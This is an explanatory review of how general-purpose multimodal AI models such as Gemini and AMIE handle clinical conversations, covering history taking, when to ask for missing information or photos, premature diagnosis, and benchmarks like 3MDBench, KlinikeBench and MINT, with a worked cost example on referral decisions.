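# Clinical conversations with general-purpose multimodal AI models: risks, safeguards and evaluation

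## General-purpose models and the clinical conversation

General-purpose multimodal models, such as Google's Gemini models, are AI models trained for broad use that accept pictures as well as text. Google did not build Gemini for medicine, but a person can describe a symptom to it, send it a photograph of a rash, and get back questions, a list of possible diagnoses and advice about seeing a doctor. Medical knowledge alone does not make such an exchange safe, because a model can store many facts about a disease and still fail to ask the question that would reveal it.

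### What happens in a consultation

A consultation starts from a complaint, and the clinician first takes a history, asking the patient about symptoms, past illness, medicines, family and circumstances. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, repeat an estimate that history taking alone yields 60 to 80% of diagnoses in some settings. They did not measure this themselves, but the figure gives an idea of how much diagnosis depends on the clinician's questions.

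The clinician uses the answers to build a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the problem. The list guides the rest of the interview, because each condition on it suggests something to ask about or look for. A red flag, such as crushing chest pain, is a symptom or finding that may signal a dangerous condition and calls for prompt action. When one appears, the clinician can cut the interview short and escalate immediately, which means directing the patient to more urgent or more capable care.

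Clinicians order tests when the history and examination leave several possible conditions that a blood sample, a heart tracing or a scan could tell apart. The clinician and patient then agree on a management plan, which may be a drug, a referral or deliberate waiting, and see at follow-up whether it worked. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, point out that two physicians with the same patient and the same information might choose different plans because their contexts differ. This makes a plan harder to mark right or wrong than a diagnosis.

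In practice, clinicians repeat these steps. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes a physician who forms an initial picture of the case, uses it to choose what to find out next, and continues until confidence passes some threshold. The clinician must also communicate with the patient throughout. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) lists six functions that medical communication should serve: fostering the relationship, gathering information, providing information, making decisions, responding to emotions, and helping the patient act on the disease and its treatment. A multiple-choice exam tests perhaps one of these functions, and only in part.

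### Why an exam question is easier

For years the standard benchmark for medical language models was MedQA, whose test set has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Med-Gemini-L 1.0, a medically tuned version of Gemini, scored 91.1% on it in 2024. One of the training questions that Saab, Tu and colleagues print is about a 20-year-old woman with heavy periods. She has always bruised easily, and her mother had similar trouble. Her platelet count is normal and one of her two clotting times is long. The answer is von Willebrand disease, an inherited bleeding disorder, and the question includes every fact that points to it.

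In a clinic, the same woman might say only that her periods are heavy. Someone has to ask about bruising, think to ask about her mother, and order the clotting tests. The person who wrote the exam question had already supplied the answers and test results, and had left out details a real patient might mention first, such as a sore knee or a new job.

In the same paper, Saab, Tu and colleagues had at least three US physicians re-examine each MedQA test question. On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked needed information, such as a figure or a laboratory result. The team treated these questions as defective and computed a revised score without them, although nearly every consultation also begins with needed information missing.

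Written case reports fall somewhere in between. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, published in *Nature* in April 2025, tested a model on 302 difficult published cases and measured top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k listed. The model reached a top-10 accuracy of 59.1%, against 33.6% for clinicians working without any aid. The result is strong for its time, but the doctors who wrote the reports had already collected the facts. Tu and colleagues make the same distinction when they call their own test, in which the system had to interview an actor, significantly harder than tests where physician and machine interpret the same fixed input. In an interview, the final list depends on the quality of the questions as well as the reasoning.

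Mistakes are also harder to spot in a conversation than in an exam, where answers can be checked against a key. A transcript still reads well when an important question is missing from it.

### Four kinds of system

Claims about "medical AI" often group systems that have little in common beyond their subject. How to interpret the evidence depends on which parts of a system its builders changed.

The simplest of the four systems is a general-purpose model with only a prompt added, a set of written instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. This system is the closest to an ordinary chatbot that a member of the public would use.

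Builders can also put the unchanged model inside a scaffold of prompts and program logic that steers the conversation and keeps notes between turns. Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) built one in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*. They concede that a sophisticated prompt might achieve a lot by itself, but they hypothesized that a safety-critical conversation needs firmer control and more reliable tracking of what is still uncertain.

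Another approach is to change a model's weights by fine-tuning, which means training it further, on medical images or text that include no consultations. Med-Gemini-M 1.5 was made this way, as were the models in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which adapt Google's smaller Gemma 3 models to medical images and text. Such models can sometimes discuss topics outside their fine-tuning data. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) describes a Med-Gemini model tuned only on data about interpreting images, with no questions about symptoms or treatments. It still gave what its developers judged to be "simple but reasonable answers" to such questions, drawing on what Gemini had learned in pretraining, the broad first stage of training.

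The last category is medical dialogue fine-tuning, which means further training the model's weights on real or simulated conversations between clinicians and patients. The categories can overlap, since a team can wrap a scaffold around a fine-tuned model.

Google's research system AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is the best-known in this field, but it is easy to misread because only some versions were trained specifically for medicine. The original conversational AMIE, described in a preprint in January 2024 and by Tu and colleagues in *Nature* in April 2025, was trained on real and simulated medical dialogues, including some it generated by talking to an AI patient and revising its replies after criticism. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used with real patients, which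 was built on Gemini 2.5 Pro "without any domain-specific fine-tuning" and relied on a scaffold of five conversation phases.

Most of the tests in the table below used simulated patients, meaning trained actors who play a patient from a written case. These tests follow the pattern of the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which examiners score consultations with actors against set criteria.

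| AMIE version | What the builders changed | What they tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases: *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (April 2025) | Tuning for diagnostic reasoning | 302 published case reports, with no patient to interview |
| Original conversational version: Tu and colleagues (preprint January 2024, journal April 2025) | Tuning on real and simulated medical dialogues | 159 scenarios with actors |
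| Multimodal version: Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (May 2025) | A scaffold around the publicly available Gemini 2.0 Flash | 105 scenarios with actors, including skin photos, heart tracings and documents |
| Clinic version: Brodeur and colleagues (March 2026) | A scaffold around Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no domain-specific fine-tuning | 100 patients, by text chat, before booked urgent-care visits |
| Disease management: Liévin and colleagues (June 2026) | Further training of a Gemini-based model, plus separate agents for talking and for planning | 100 scenarios with actors, three visits each |

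The base model, the scaffold, the setting and the people chatting with the system all changed between the original and the clinic version, so these two studies cannot separate the effects of those changes. The table therefore does not show that dialogue training became unnecessary once the base models got good enough, and the most recently published version in it went back to further training.

Judging by the table, the clinic version is closer to an ordinary chatbot than the 2024 original was, because it uses a general model's weights. It is still some way from one, since a person using a chatbot at home has neither the five-phase scaffold nor the physician who watched every conversation in the clinic study. Google has also released newer general models than any in the table, so each result describes only the model named beside it, on that date.

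### The Med-Gemini demonstration of 2024

The Med-Gemini paper of April 2024 offered an early and much-noticed sign that a model might manage a clinical conversation without dialogue training. A user played a patient in a conversation with Med-Gemini-M 1.5, which Google made by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on medical images with accompanying text. The user's case came from a collection of skin images that the team had kept out of the fine-tuning data.

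The user asked about itchy lumps on the legs and arms, and the model asked for a picture. After receiving one, it asked a follow-up question and then correctly diagnosed prurigo nodularis, a chronic skin disease that produces hard, intensely itchy nodules. It based its explanation on features in the photograph and the symptoms the user had described. It then suggested next steps and possible treatments, and left the final decision to experts.

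Saab, Tu and colleagues attribute the model's conversational ability to the original Gemini model and its knowledge of medical images to fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data fit this account. They consist of questions and answers about radiology and pathology images, captions for radiology images, chest X-rays with their reports, and skin photographs with diagnostic labels, with no consultations. In the discussion, the team calls the conversational abilities promising because the model has them "without any specific medical dialogue fine-tuning", but acknowledges that it has not rigorously benchmarked clinical conversation.

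"Fine-tuning" refers only to the last stage of training, so the term leaves open whether Gemini's pretraining data included medical conversations. How much credit belongs to the base model and how much to fine-tuning is also only inferred from the contents of the tuning data. The section on the dialogues doesn't describe running the same case on plain Gemini 1.5 Pro, which would have directly tested what the base model could do alone.

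The team also collected comments from dermatologists, and Fierce Healthcare, a trade news site, reported one reviewer's. The reviewer praised the model's "impressive diagnostic accuracy" in identifying a fairly rare condition from one photograph and a brief description, and found its range of treatments complete. But the reviewer said the model should have asked for more photographs, offered a differential diagnosis instead of a single answer, and told the patient that the disease has no cure, though treatment can improve the symptoms.

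The first two criticisms conflict with the paper's own assessment. Saab, Tu and colleagues list arriving at the right diagnosis "efficiently" among the merits of the conversation, but the dermatologist thought the consultation closed too soon. Nothing went wrong because the diagnosis was correct. If the lumps had been something else, the lack of photographs and alternative diagnoses would have let the error through.

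The transcript shows that a model with no dialogue fine-tuning can detect that a picture is missing and request one, which was useful to know in 2024. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the team chose the example and doesn't report how many conversations they tried. If a model behaved this well in only one conversation out of ten, anyone who ran ten conversations would still have about a 65% chance of getting at least one good transcript (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A single case also doesn't show what the model would do with a blurred photograph, a patient who has no camera, or a lump that turns out to be cancer.

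The paper contains a hint that the variation is real. In a companion dialogue, a primary care doctor discussed a chest X-ray with the same model, which correctly identified mild degenerative changes in the spine. With some prompt wordings, however, the model left those changes out of its report, particularly when the prompt directed it to another part of the anatomy. Saab, Tu and colleagues describe both dialogues as the "art of the possible" and write that the system would not be appropriate for real diagnosis without considerable further research. In Google's announcement, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, Corrado and Barral (2024) likewise state that Med-Gemini is not a commercial product and that testing should include human experts in the loop.

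### Asking, stopping and deferring

The skin consultation required several abilities, and the safety of any such system depends on how reliably it has them. One is noticing that a fact or picture is missing and asking for it. Med-Gemini did this once, and the dermatologist wanted it to do so again. Another is knowing when to stop asking, either because there is enough information to name a diagnosis or because a red flag makes the case too urgent for more questions.

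The third ability is deferring, which means leaving the diagnosis or treatment decision to a named or available clinician. It is the easiest to fake. Med-Gemini left the final decision to experts, but only after naming a disease and going through the treatments for it. That is individualized medical advice, a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to one patient, and a patient may well act on it whatever the closing sentence recommends. A system can also do well on one of these abilities and badly on another, and a diagnostic accuracy score will not show which.

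## Asking for missing information

Whether the extra photographs that the dermatologist wanted Med-Gemini to ask for would have helped depends on what the patient or a doctor would have done differently after seeing them. This suggests that a question is useful if at least one possible answer could change the action taken. A patient with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance whether or not the pain gets worse after meals, so asking about meals isn't useful. Asking someone with a mild rash about new medicines usually is, because stopping a medicine may be the treatment.

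### A worked example

In an invented example, someone describes a symptom to a chat system, and in 5% of people who describe it this way the cause is a dangerous condition. The system can refer the person for a same-day doctor's appointment or give self-care advice. Missing a case of the condition causes 50 units of harm. A needless referral causes 1 unit, which covers the lost afternoon, the worry and the appointment that someone else could have used. For simplicity, referring someone who has the condition counts as no harm.

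If the system asks nothing, the average loss per person is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units when it sends everyone home and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units when it refers everyone, so referring everyone is the better policy.

Now let the system ask one question first. It has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that 80% of people with the condition answer "yes", and a specificity of 90%, meaning that 90% of people without it answer "no". Among 1,000 people the answers come out like this:

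| | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Do not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A "yes" raises the probability of the condition from 5% to about 30% (40 of 135), and a "no" lowers it to about 1.2% (10 of 865). If the probability is p, the expected loss is 50p for sending the person home and 1 − p for referring them. These are equal at p = 1/51, so referral is better when p is above about 2%. The system should therefore refer people who answer "yes" and send home those who answer "no". Per 1,000 people, this results in 95 needless referrals and 10 missed cases, a total loss of 95 + 500 = 595 units, or 0.595 per person instead of 0.95.

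Some people will object to this result because ten people in every thousand now go home with the dangerous condition, whereas referring everyone missed nobody. The whole gain comes from sparing 855 healthy people a trip. If a missed case were more than 85.5 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, even people who answered "no" should be referred, and the question would be useless because it wouldn't change the decision. Having a chat model send people home after a "no" therefore depends on a judgment about how much worse a missed case is, whether or not its builders ever wrote that judgment down.

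The question's accuracy also matters. If its sensitivity were 60%, a "no" would leave the probability at about 2.3%, still above the threshold, so the system should refer the person whatever they answer.

Some systems would still ask the weaker question because its answer provides some information. *MedClarify* (2026) describes an AI agent that lists candidate diagnoses and then picks follow-up questions by expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty across the list. In the example, if the list has only two possibilities (condition or no condition), the expected gain is about 0.05 bits for the 60% question and 0.09 for the 80% question. The weaker question scores more than half as high as the stronger one, even though asking it wouldn't change what happens to any patient.

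Information gain, however, can be calculated without assigning costs, and *MedClarify* reports that questions chosen this way improved diagnostic accuracy on several test sets. It also favors questions that are weak individually but useful together. Suppose the system asks two different 60% questions, and the answers are independent of each other among people with the condition and among people without it. Two "no" answers then bring the probability down to about 1%, below the threshold, and the expected cost falls to about 0.58, slightly lower than with the single strong question. A question is therefore useful if its answer could change the action, either alone or together with the answers that follow.

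### How multimodal AMIE picks a question

Saab and colleagues built the May 2025 multimodal version of AMIE to choose questions by what is missing from the patient's record and what is uncertain in the diagnosis, without explicit costs. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies the judgements, and the scaffold calls on it in a loop:

1. The scaffold opens a structured patient profile. It holds the main complaint and its history, age, sex and race, the symptoms the patient has reported or denied, past illness, family, social and travel history, and medicines. The profile starts almost empty.
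2. As part of the profile, the model keeps a list of knowledge gaps in order of priority.
3. After the first few exchanges, the model drafts a differential diagnosis that the patient doesn't see, and revises it as the conversation goes on.
4. A separate call to the model reads the conversation and the draft list and decides whether to continue the interview.
5. If the interview continues, the model writes a question aimed at a gap in the profile or at a doubt between diagnoses. It may instead request a photograph, a heart tracing (ECG) or a document. For a rash it can ask for another angle, better light or an earlier picture, and for heart symptoms it asks for an ECG only if the patient has one.
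6. The patient's reply goes into the profile and the differential, and the loop starts again. If the reply includes an image, the model first has to describe it in detail, for example the shape, colour and distribution of a skin lesion.

After the interview, the system asks another round of questions to support or rule out the conditions on its list before showing the list to the patient.

Two transcripts of conversations with actors show the loop, alongside internal notes that the actors could not see. In one, a woman describes small, red, raised spots in a line on her hands. She says the itching gets worse at night and her husband has begun to itch. The notes already list scabies first, ahead of lice and contact dermatitis, and the lack of any image as a gap. AMIE asks for a picture and whether she has tried any creams. After seeing the picture, it upgrades scabies from suspected to probable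 and asks if her husband has the same rash.

This is a sensible interview, but it is hard to say whether the photograph was worth requesting. Scabies was the leading diagnosis both before and after the model saw it. The request was useful only if a different picture would have changed the advice, which is plausible, since a rash that looked badly infected would need different care.

In the other, odder transcript, a 37-year-old woman reports tiredness and weight gain and sends her blood results in her first message. Several turns later, AMIE's internal notes still list thyroid tests as a knowledge gap. The other two gaps listed are bowel habits and weight gain, though both entries already contain her answers. AMIE also leaves the blood results out of its summary of her case and reads them only when she asks to go through them. Her thyroid-stimulating hormone is 10.0, against a normal range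 of 0.4 to 4.0, and hypothyroidism becomes the confirmed probable diagnosis.

Saab and colleagues offer this exchange as an example of closing an information gap, but it was the patient who closed it. To ask for missing information, a system needs an accurate record of what the patient has already provided, and here the record was wrong. A less assertive patient might have left without anyone reading the test that explained her symptoms.

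### What the scaffold added

Saab and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system and measures the difference, to test whether the scaffold helps. They compared Gemini 2.0 Flash using the full scaffold with the same model given only domain-specific instructions. Both versions interviewed patients simulated by an AI model, and an auto-rater, also built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the results. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for instructions only and the second is for the full scaffold.

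| Simulated cases | Top-1 accuracy | Information gathering (1 to 5) | Share of conversations with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents | 0.89 → 0.98 | 4.00 → 4.17 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| Skin photos (PAD-UFES-20) | 0.75 → 0.84 | 4.00 → 4.05 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Skin photos (SCIN) | 0.49 → 0.54 | 3.99 → 4.02 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| ECGs (PTB-XL) | 0.20 → 0.28 | 4.00 → 4.03 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

Accuracy rose on every set, although the scaffolded system still put the wrong diagnosis first in 72% of the ECG cases. The figures in the column most relevant to questioning barely changed. The scaffold also makes the model describe images in detail, keep a running differential and check it before presenting it, and the ablation removed all of these at once. Better questions may explain some of the accuracy gain, but the experiment can't show how much.

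In a companion experiment, diagnosis was markedly less accurate from images alone than from images plus a conversation, which supports the value of taking a history. But the version that held conversations also had the full scaffold, so the experiment again cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the scaffold.

Hallucination here means fabricated information, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned or access to records that the system doesn't have. Saab and colleagues call the rates negligible but acknowledge that they were sometimes higher with the scaffold. Even at four conversations in a hundred, these errors matter in a system that chooses its questions from a list of missing information, because an invented answer removes an item from the list and the system never asks the patient about it.

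The setup is also somewhat circular. The ECG collection records only age and sex, so the team had Gemini 2.0 Flash use web search to help fill in plausible symptoms and medical history. The same model then wrote the detailed scenarios, conducted the interviews and rated them. The questions Gemini tends to ask are therefore likely to have answers in the scenarios it wrote, which may not be true of real patients. The team checked the auto-rater against specialists, and its rankings agreed with one specialist's about as well as another specialist's did. But that check used conversations from an earlier text-only study, so it didn't cover the handling of images. The team's comparison with doctors used human actors, but it had no arm without the scaffold.

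### How much a conversation recovers

*3MDBench* (Sviridov, Miftakhova and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the questions a model asks. It has 3,013 cases covering 34 diagnoses common in telemedicine. Each case has a picture, one basic complaint and some additional complaints, such as how long the problem has lasted and which areas it affects. The model in the doctor's role starts with the picture and the basic complaint, and must get the rest by talking to a second model, Llama-3-8B, which plays a patient with one of four temperaments. After a conversation of up to 28 messages, a third model extracts the diagnosis and grades the doctor's conduct.

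The team gave GPT-4o-mini the same cases under different conditions. They report F1 scores out of 100, which balance how many cases of each disease a model finds against how often it is right when it names that disease. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.4 from the picture and the basic complaint alone, 54.2 after a conversation, and 66.8 when the researchers gave it every complaint.

The full set of complaints therefore added 16.4 points to the score, and the conversation recovered 3.8 of them, a little under a quarter. Having the model reason privately before each reply raised the score to 56.9, recovering about 40% of the 16.4 points. Sviridov and colleagues attribute the gap to the model, which often missed key symptoms or stopped asking too soon.

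The simulated patient, played by Llama-3-8B, may partly explain the poor result. In the team's checks, only 65% of Llama's replies were relevant to what the doctor had just said, compared with 82% for GPT-4o-mini in the same role. The team chose Llama partly to keep the benchmark free of proprietary models. The 66.8 figure may also be too high, because GPT-4o-mini could see the picture and the diagnosis when it wrote the additional complaints. A real patient's account would probably point to the diagnosis less clearly.

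GPT-4o-mini's score was limited not only by its questions but evidently also by how much it missed in the photographs. Adding the top three guesses from an image classifier trained on similar pictures raised the score from 56.9 to 70.3, higher than supplying every complaint did.

The conduct grades barely reflected any of this. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.99 out of 1 for asking about medical history and 1.0 for asking about current symptoms. Nearly any interview will satisfy an item like "enquires about current symptoms", even one that leaves out the symptom that matters.

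The patients' temperaments made no statistically significant difference to F1, but the doctor model rarely probed further when patients were terse, and those conversations ended about four turns earlier on average. In a simulated eczema case, the model asked about exposure to new products and a terse patient replied "No". A more talkative patient went on to mention that shoes and socks made the itching worse.

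### Question quality in 2026

GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, so these scores are out of date. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for 31 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 333 cases written by clinicians. For each case, the clinicians listed the must-ask topics that any competent interviewer should raise, typically about four. The tested model questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and records a diagnosis. GPT-5.4-mini plays the patient and separately judges which topics the tested model raised. Facts that the patient volunteers don't count.

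| Model | Must-ask topics raised | Correct diagnosis | All criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.9% | 90.7% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 87.4% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 86.2% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.8% | 29.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.6% | 51.4% | 0.6% |

On this measure, the strongest models request far more of the information they need than GPT-4o-mini does, but an average near 90% still means that they miss some topics. If a model had an independent 90% chance of raising each of the four topics, it would cover all four in only about 66% of cases (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

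The last column covers more than questioning. To pass a case, a model must also complete every action that the clinicians required, such as particular tests or referrals. Claude Opus 5 did so in only 44.1% of cases. Missed actions account for more of the failures than missed questions do.

DeepSeek V4 Pro raised nearly as many topics as the leading models but got the diagnosis right in fewer than a third of cases. When it received the intake information in a single message, it was right 63.9% of the time. Fang and colleagues note that the interactive setting tests control of the dialogue as well as information gathering. Still, a model can ask about the right things and fail to draw the right conclusion from the answers.

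A must-ask topic is one that a clinician has judged in advance to be important. Other 2026 benchmarks use related measures. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) takes follow-up questions from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria from physicians, and labels them by diagnostic importance. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) scores history taking, safety-critical errors and dialogue efficiency, so in principle a system loses points if it finds the decisive fact only by asking about everything.

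Questions that matter for the diagnosis are often useful to the patient, but not always. Two viral rashes may call for the same advice, in which case a question that distinguishes them doesn't help the patient. A more direct test of usefulness would rerun a simulated case with one answer reversed and check whether the advice changes when it should. KlinikeBench has most of the parts for such a test, at least for text. It provides examination findings as written results, so it doesn't show whether a model asks for a photograph when one is needed.

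### Hard cases for the definition

Sometimes the patient can't supply what the system asks for. The rash may be in the middle of the back of someone who lives alone, or the phone may have no working camera. The request is still reasonable, but the system can go wrong in how it handles the missing answer. Suppose the question in the worked example is a request for a photograph, and one person in five can't send one for reasons unrelated to the illness. If the system refers those people, as it would have done without asking, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.595 + 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.67. If it treats the missing photograph as a reassuring one and sends them home, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.595 + 0.2 × 2.5 ≈ 0.98, which is worse than the 0.95 from referring everyone without asking.

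Simulations can hide this mistake. KlinikeBench fills some missing history fields with default entries and missing vital signs with fixed fallback values, so the model gets an answer when the information would be missing in a clinic. A benchmark for safe questioning should leave the information out and check that the model treats it as missing. The model could then ask for a description in words, suggest that someone else take the picture, or advise the patient to see a clinician.

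Asking for an intimate image places a heavy burden on the patient, even when the picture is easy to take. In the example, the question saves 0.355 units per person, so the request does more harm than good if the embarrassment or the risk of a leak is worse for each patient than about a third of a needless referral. Many such requests aren't justified anyway, because the picture wouldn't change the next step. A breast lump needs an examination in person whatever the photograph looks like, and a genital sore will usually need a swab. Where a picture could affect whether the patient should go today or next week, the system can ask for a description first, explain why a picture would help, and offer an examination as an equal alternative. A chat system often can't tell whether the patient is a child, which is a strong reason for its builders to rule out requests for intimate images altogether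 and have it send the patient to a clinician.

Some questions frighten people. Asking about blood in the stool or unexplained weight loss may suggest to a worried patient that they could have cancer. These questions usually pass the test easily, because a "yes" leads to an examination, and a few minutes of worry matter much less than a missed tumour. The bigger danger is that fear leads some ill people to say "no". This lowers the question's sensitivity, and in the worked example, a "no" can't justify sending someone home if sensitivity is below about 66%. The wording of a question therefore affects its accuracy. It can help to say that the question is routine and explain why it matters. It can also help to ask again in different words after a flat "no", which GPT-4o-mini rarely did with terse patients in 3MDBench.

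The last difficulty is that a long interview may do harm as a whole even when each question looks useful. Length also doesn't guarantee good questions. *Note2Chat* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini averaged more than 27 turns per conversation and still recovered little of the relevant history. Fang and colleagues gave newer models more steps on 50 of their cases. GPT-6 Astra raised 88.9% of must-ask topics under the standard limit and 89.0% with no limit on steps. But the models could still take only ten turns with the patient, so they could use the extra steps for tests and records but not for a longer interview. This result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of longer interviews.

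We can count delay as a harm in the same way as embarrassment. In the worked example, the question correctly identifies 40 ill people per 1,000, all of whom wait for care while the system asks it. If the wait harms each of them by more than about 9 units, which is less than a fifth of the harm of missing the condition, asking loses its 355-unit advantage and the system should refer everyone at once. For a symptom that worsens by the minute, a slow interview can easily do that much harm. Some questions don't have to delay care, because a system can tell the patient to call an ambulance first and ask about medicines and allergies while the ambulance is on the way.

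## Deciding when there is enough information

A system has to stop asking questions at some point, because a long interview can delay care. But if it names a diagnosis before the evidence supports one, it commits prematurely, an error doctors call premature closure. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of patients who have several conditions at once, defines premature closure as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis. In a 2005 study of diagnostic errors in internal medicine that *CLIMB* cites, premature closure was the most common cognitive factor.

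A system can reasonably form an early guess if it keeps testing it, as multimodal AMIE does with its draft differential. It can also reasonably send someone to hospital because of a red flag before it knows the exact diagnosis, since that decision doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

Like committing to a diagnosis too early, two other failures can lower a system's accuracy. A model may have all the evidence and still name the wrong disease, or it may keep asking questions when it already has what it needs. To tell these failures apart, researchers can give the model the rest of the evidence and see whether a wrong answer becomes right. A model that commits too early can also be right by luck. If it calls every headache a tension headache, it will be right about most people.

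### Exam cases cut into turns

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) presents MINT, a benchmark that runs this kind of test on 1,035 exam-style cases, 600 of them from MedQA. A language model, Qwen3-32B, cut each case into pieces, such as the patient's age and sex, the main complaint, the examination and the laboratory results. Cases averaged about nine turns. To check that the cutting lost little information, the team rejoined the pieces and found that accuracy was, on average, less than one percentage point lower than on the original cases.

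In the first setting, the tested model sees the diagnostic question and its answer options, then receives information about the patient one piece at a time. At each turn, it must choose "wait", "answer" or "change" (which replaces an earlier answer) and give its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. Its instructions are to wait if the information is insufficient. In the second setting, the same pieces arrive in the same order, but the question appears only at the end.

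The team tested eleven models: four open general-purpose models, four tuned for medicine, and three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini). The table shows results for five of them on nine-turn cases that began with the question. The last column gives their accuracy when they received the whole case at once.

| Model | Average turn of first answer | Never answered | First answer correct | Correct with whole case |
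|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 7.2 | 46.7% | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 22.0% | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| o4-mini | 4.1 | 2.2% | 82.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.7 | 1.6% | 80.4% | 96.1% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 1.0 | 0.0% | 40.7% | 90.7% |

Med42-v2-70B, a model tuned for medicine, answered at the first turn in 99.9% of cases, when it had been given only the question and the options. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

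The paper's headline figure is that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns. The chart behind it covers only GPT-5-mini, in cases split into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns. The paper reports that 18.5% of these early answers were wrong. Most were therefore right, which isn't surprising when a model can choose from a short list of options. The 55% figure measures how early the model answered, and the model may have had enough information for some of those answers.

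Fang, Chen and colleagues also report that models that wait longer before answering lose less accuracy compared with seeing the whole case. The table seems to support this, but some of the apparent benefit probably comes from skipping hard cases. First-answer accuracy must exclude the cases a model never answered, because MedGemma-27B's accuracy (77.3%) and its share of unanswered cases (46.7%) add up to more than 100%. Counting every case, the first answer was correct about 79% of the time for GPT-5-mini, 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 41% for MedGemma-27B.

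Claude Sonnet 4.6 could solve nearly all these cases when given all the information at once. Many of the times it didn't answer, it therefore had enough information to do so. The printed instructions don't tell the model which turn is the last, so it may sometimes have held off answering until it had further information, which was never provided.

### Correcting an early answer

The commercial models were good at correcting themselves. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time. It later changed a wrong answer to the right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%, which brought its final accuracy to 94.8%. It scored 95.0% when the question came last, so answering early barely lowered its final accuracy.

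Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed a wrong answer to a right one in 6.2% of MedQA cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 0.6%. But Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, became less accurate, because it changed right answers to wrong ones in 16.0% of cases and wrong answers to right ones in only 9.6%.

The models could make these corrections because MINT kept supplying new facts regardless of what they did. In a consultation, the patient may give no more information after hearing a diagnosis, either because the system stops asking or because they leave with the answer they came for. First-answer accuracy is the better guide to what happens to that patient. Final accuracy is more relevant when the patient stays and keeps supplying information, but even then they may be worse off than in MINT if they dispute a correct answer and the model abandons it.

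Across models and datasets, accuracy with the question last was on average 20.1 percentage points higher than first-answer accuracy with the question first. The largest gain was 62.6 percentage points (given as "62.6%" in the abstract), for Med42-v2-70B on one set of skin cases, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 91.9%. That gain mostly shows that seeing the patient's details works better than guessing without them. On MedQA, the gain was 18.5 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

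Fang, Chen and colleagues describe withholding the question as a way to analyze models, not a realistic way to deploy them. Patients often start by asking what is wrong. A developer could imitate the method by having one part of the system take the history and only then asking another for a diagnosis, but something would still have to decide when the history was complete.

### Laboratory results as a lure

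Some kinds of evidence seem to prompt an answer more than others. MINT took MedQA cases with laboratory results, fixed their length at ten turns, and placed the results at turn 2, 5 or 10. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the same turn as the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9% at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10.

The turn-2 figure was 88.0% for diseases that doctors diagnose largely from blood or other laboratory tests, and 45.5% for other diseases. Answering as soon as the results arrive may be reasonable for the first group, but it is more worrying for the second.

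The evidence for this effect is weaker than it first appears. The team had 249 cases with laboratory results, but all these percentages fit counts out of just 36 cases, 25 of which would be the laboratory-dependent ones. The comparison also favors finding the effect when results arrive early, because GPT-5-mini usually answers by about the fourth turn. When results arrive at turn 5 or 10, it has often already given its first answer.

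Moving the laboratory results made little difference to accuracy. GPT-5-mini's first answers were right in 76.8% of cases with the results early, 77.6% in the middle and 77.1% late. According to the abstract, saving such evidence for later prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. That number matches the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers with the question first (69.1%) and its answers with the question last (92.4%). The laboratory results came late in both, so the gap measures the effect of when the question appears. The experiment suggests that early test results speed up the first answer, but gives little reason to think they make it less accurate.

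### From written case to conversation

MINT supplies the evidence to the model, whereas in a consultation the model has to ask for it. The best-known early test of that harder task was CRAFT-MD, described in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). It used 2,000 written cases, with a second AI model playing the patient. The tested model questioned this simulated patient before giving a diagnosis. The models tested, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

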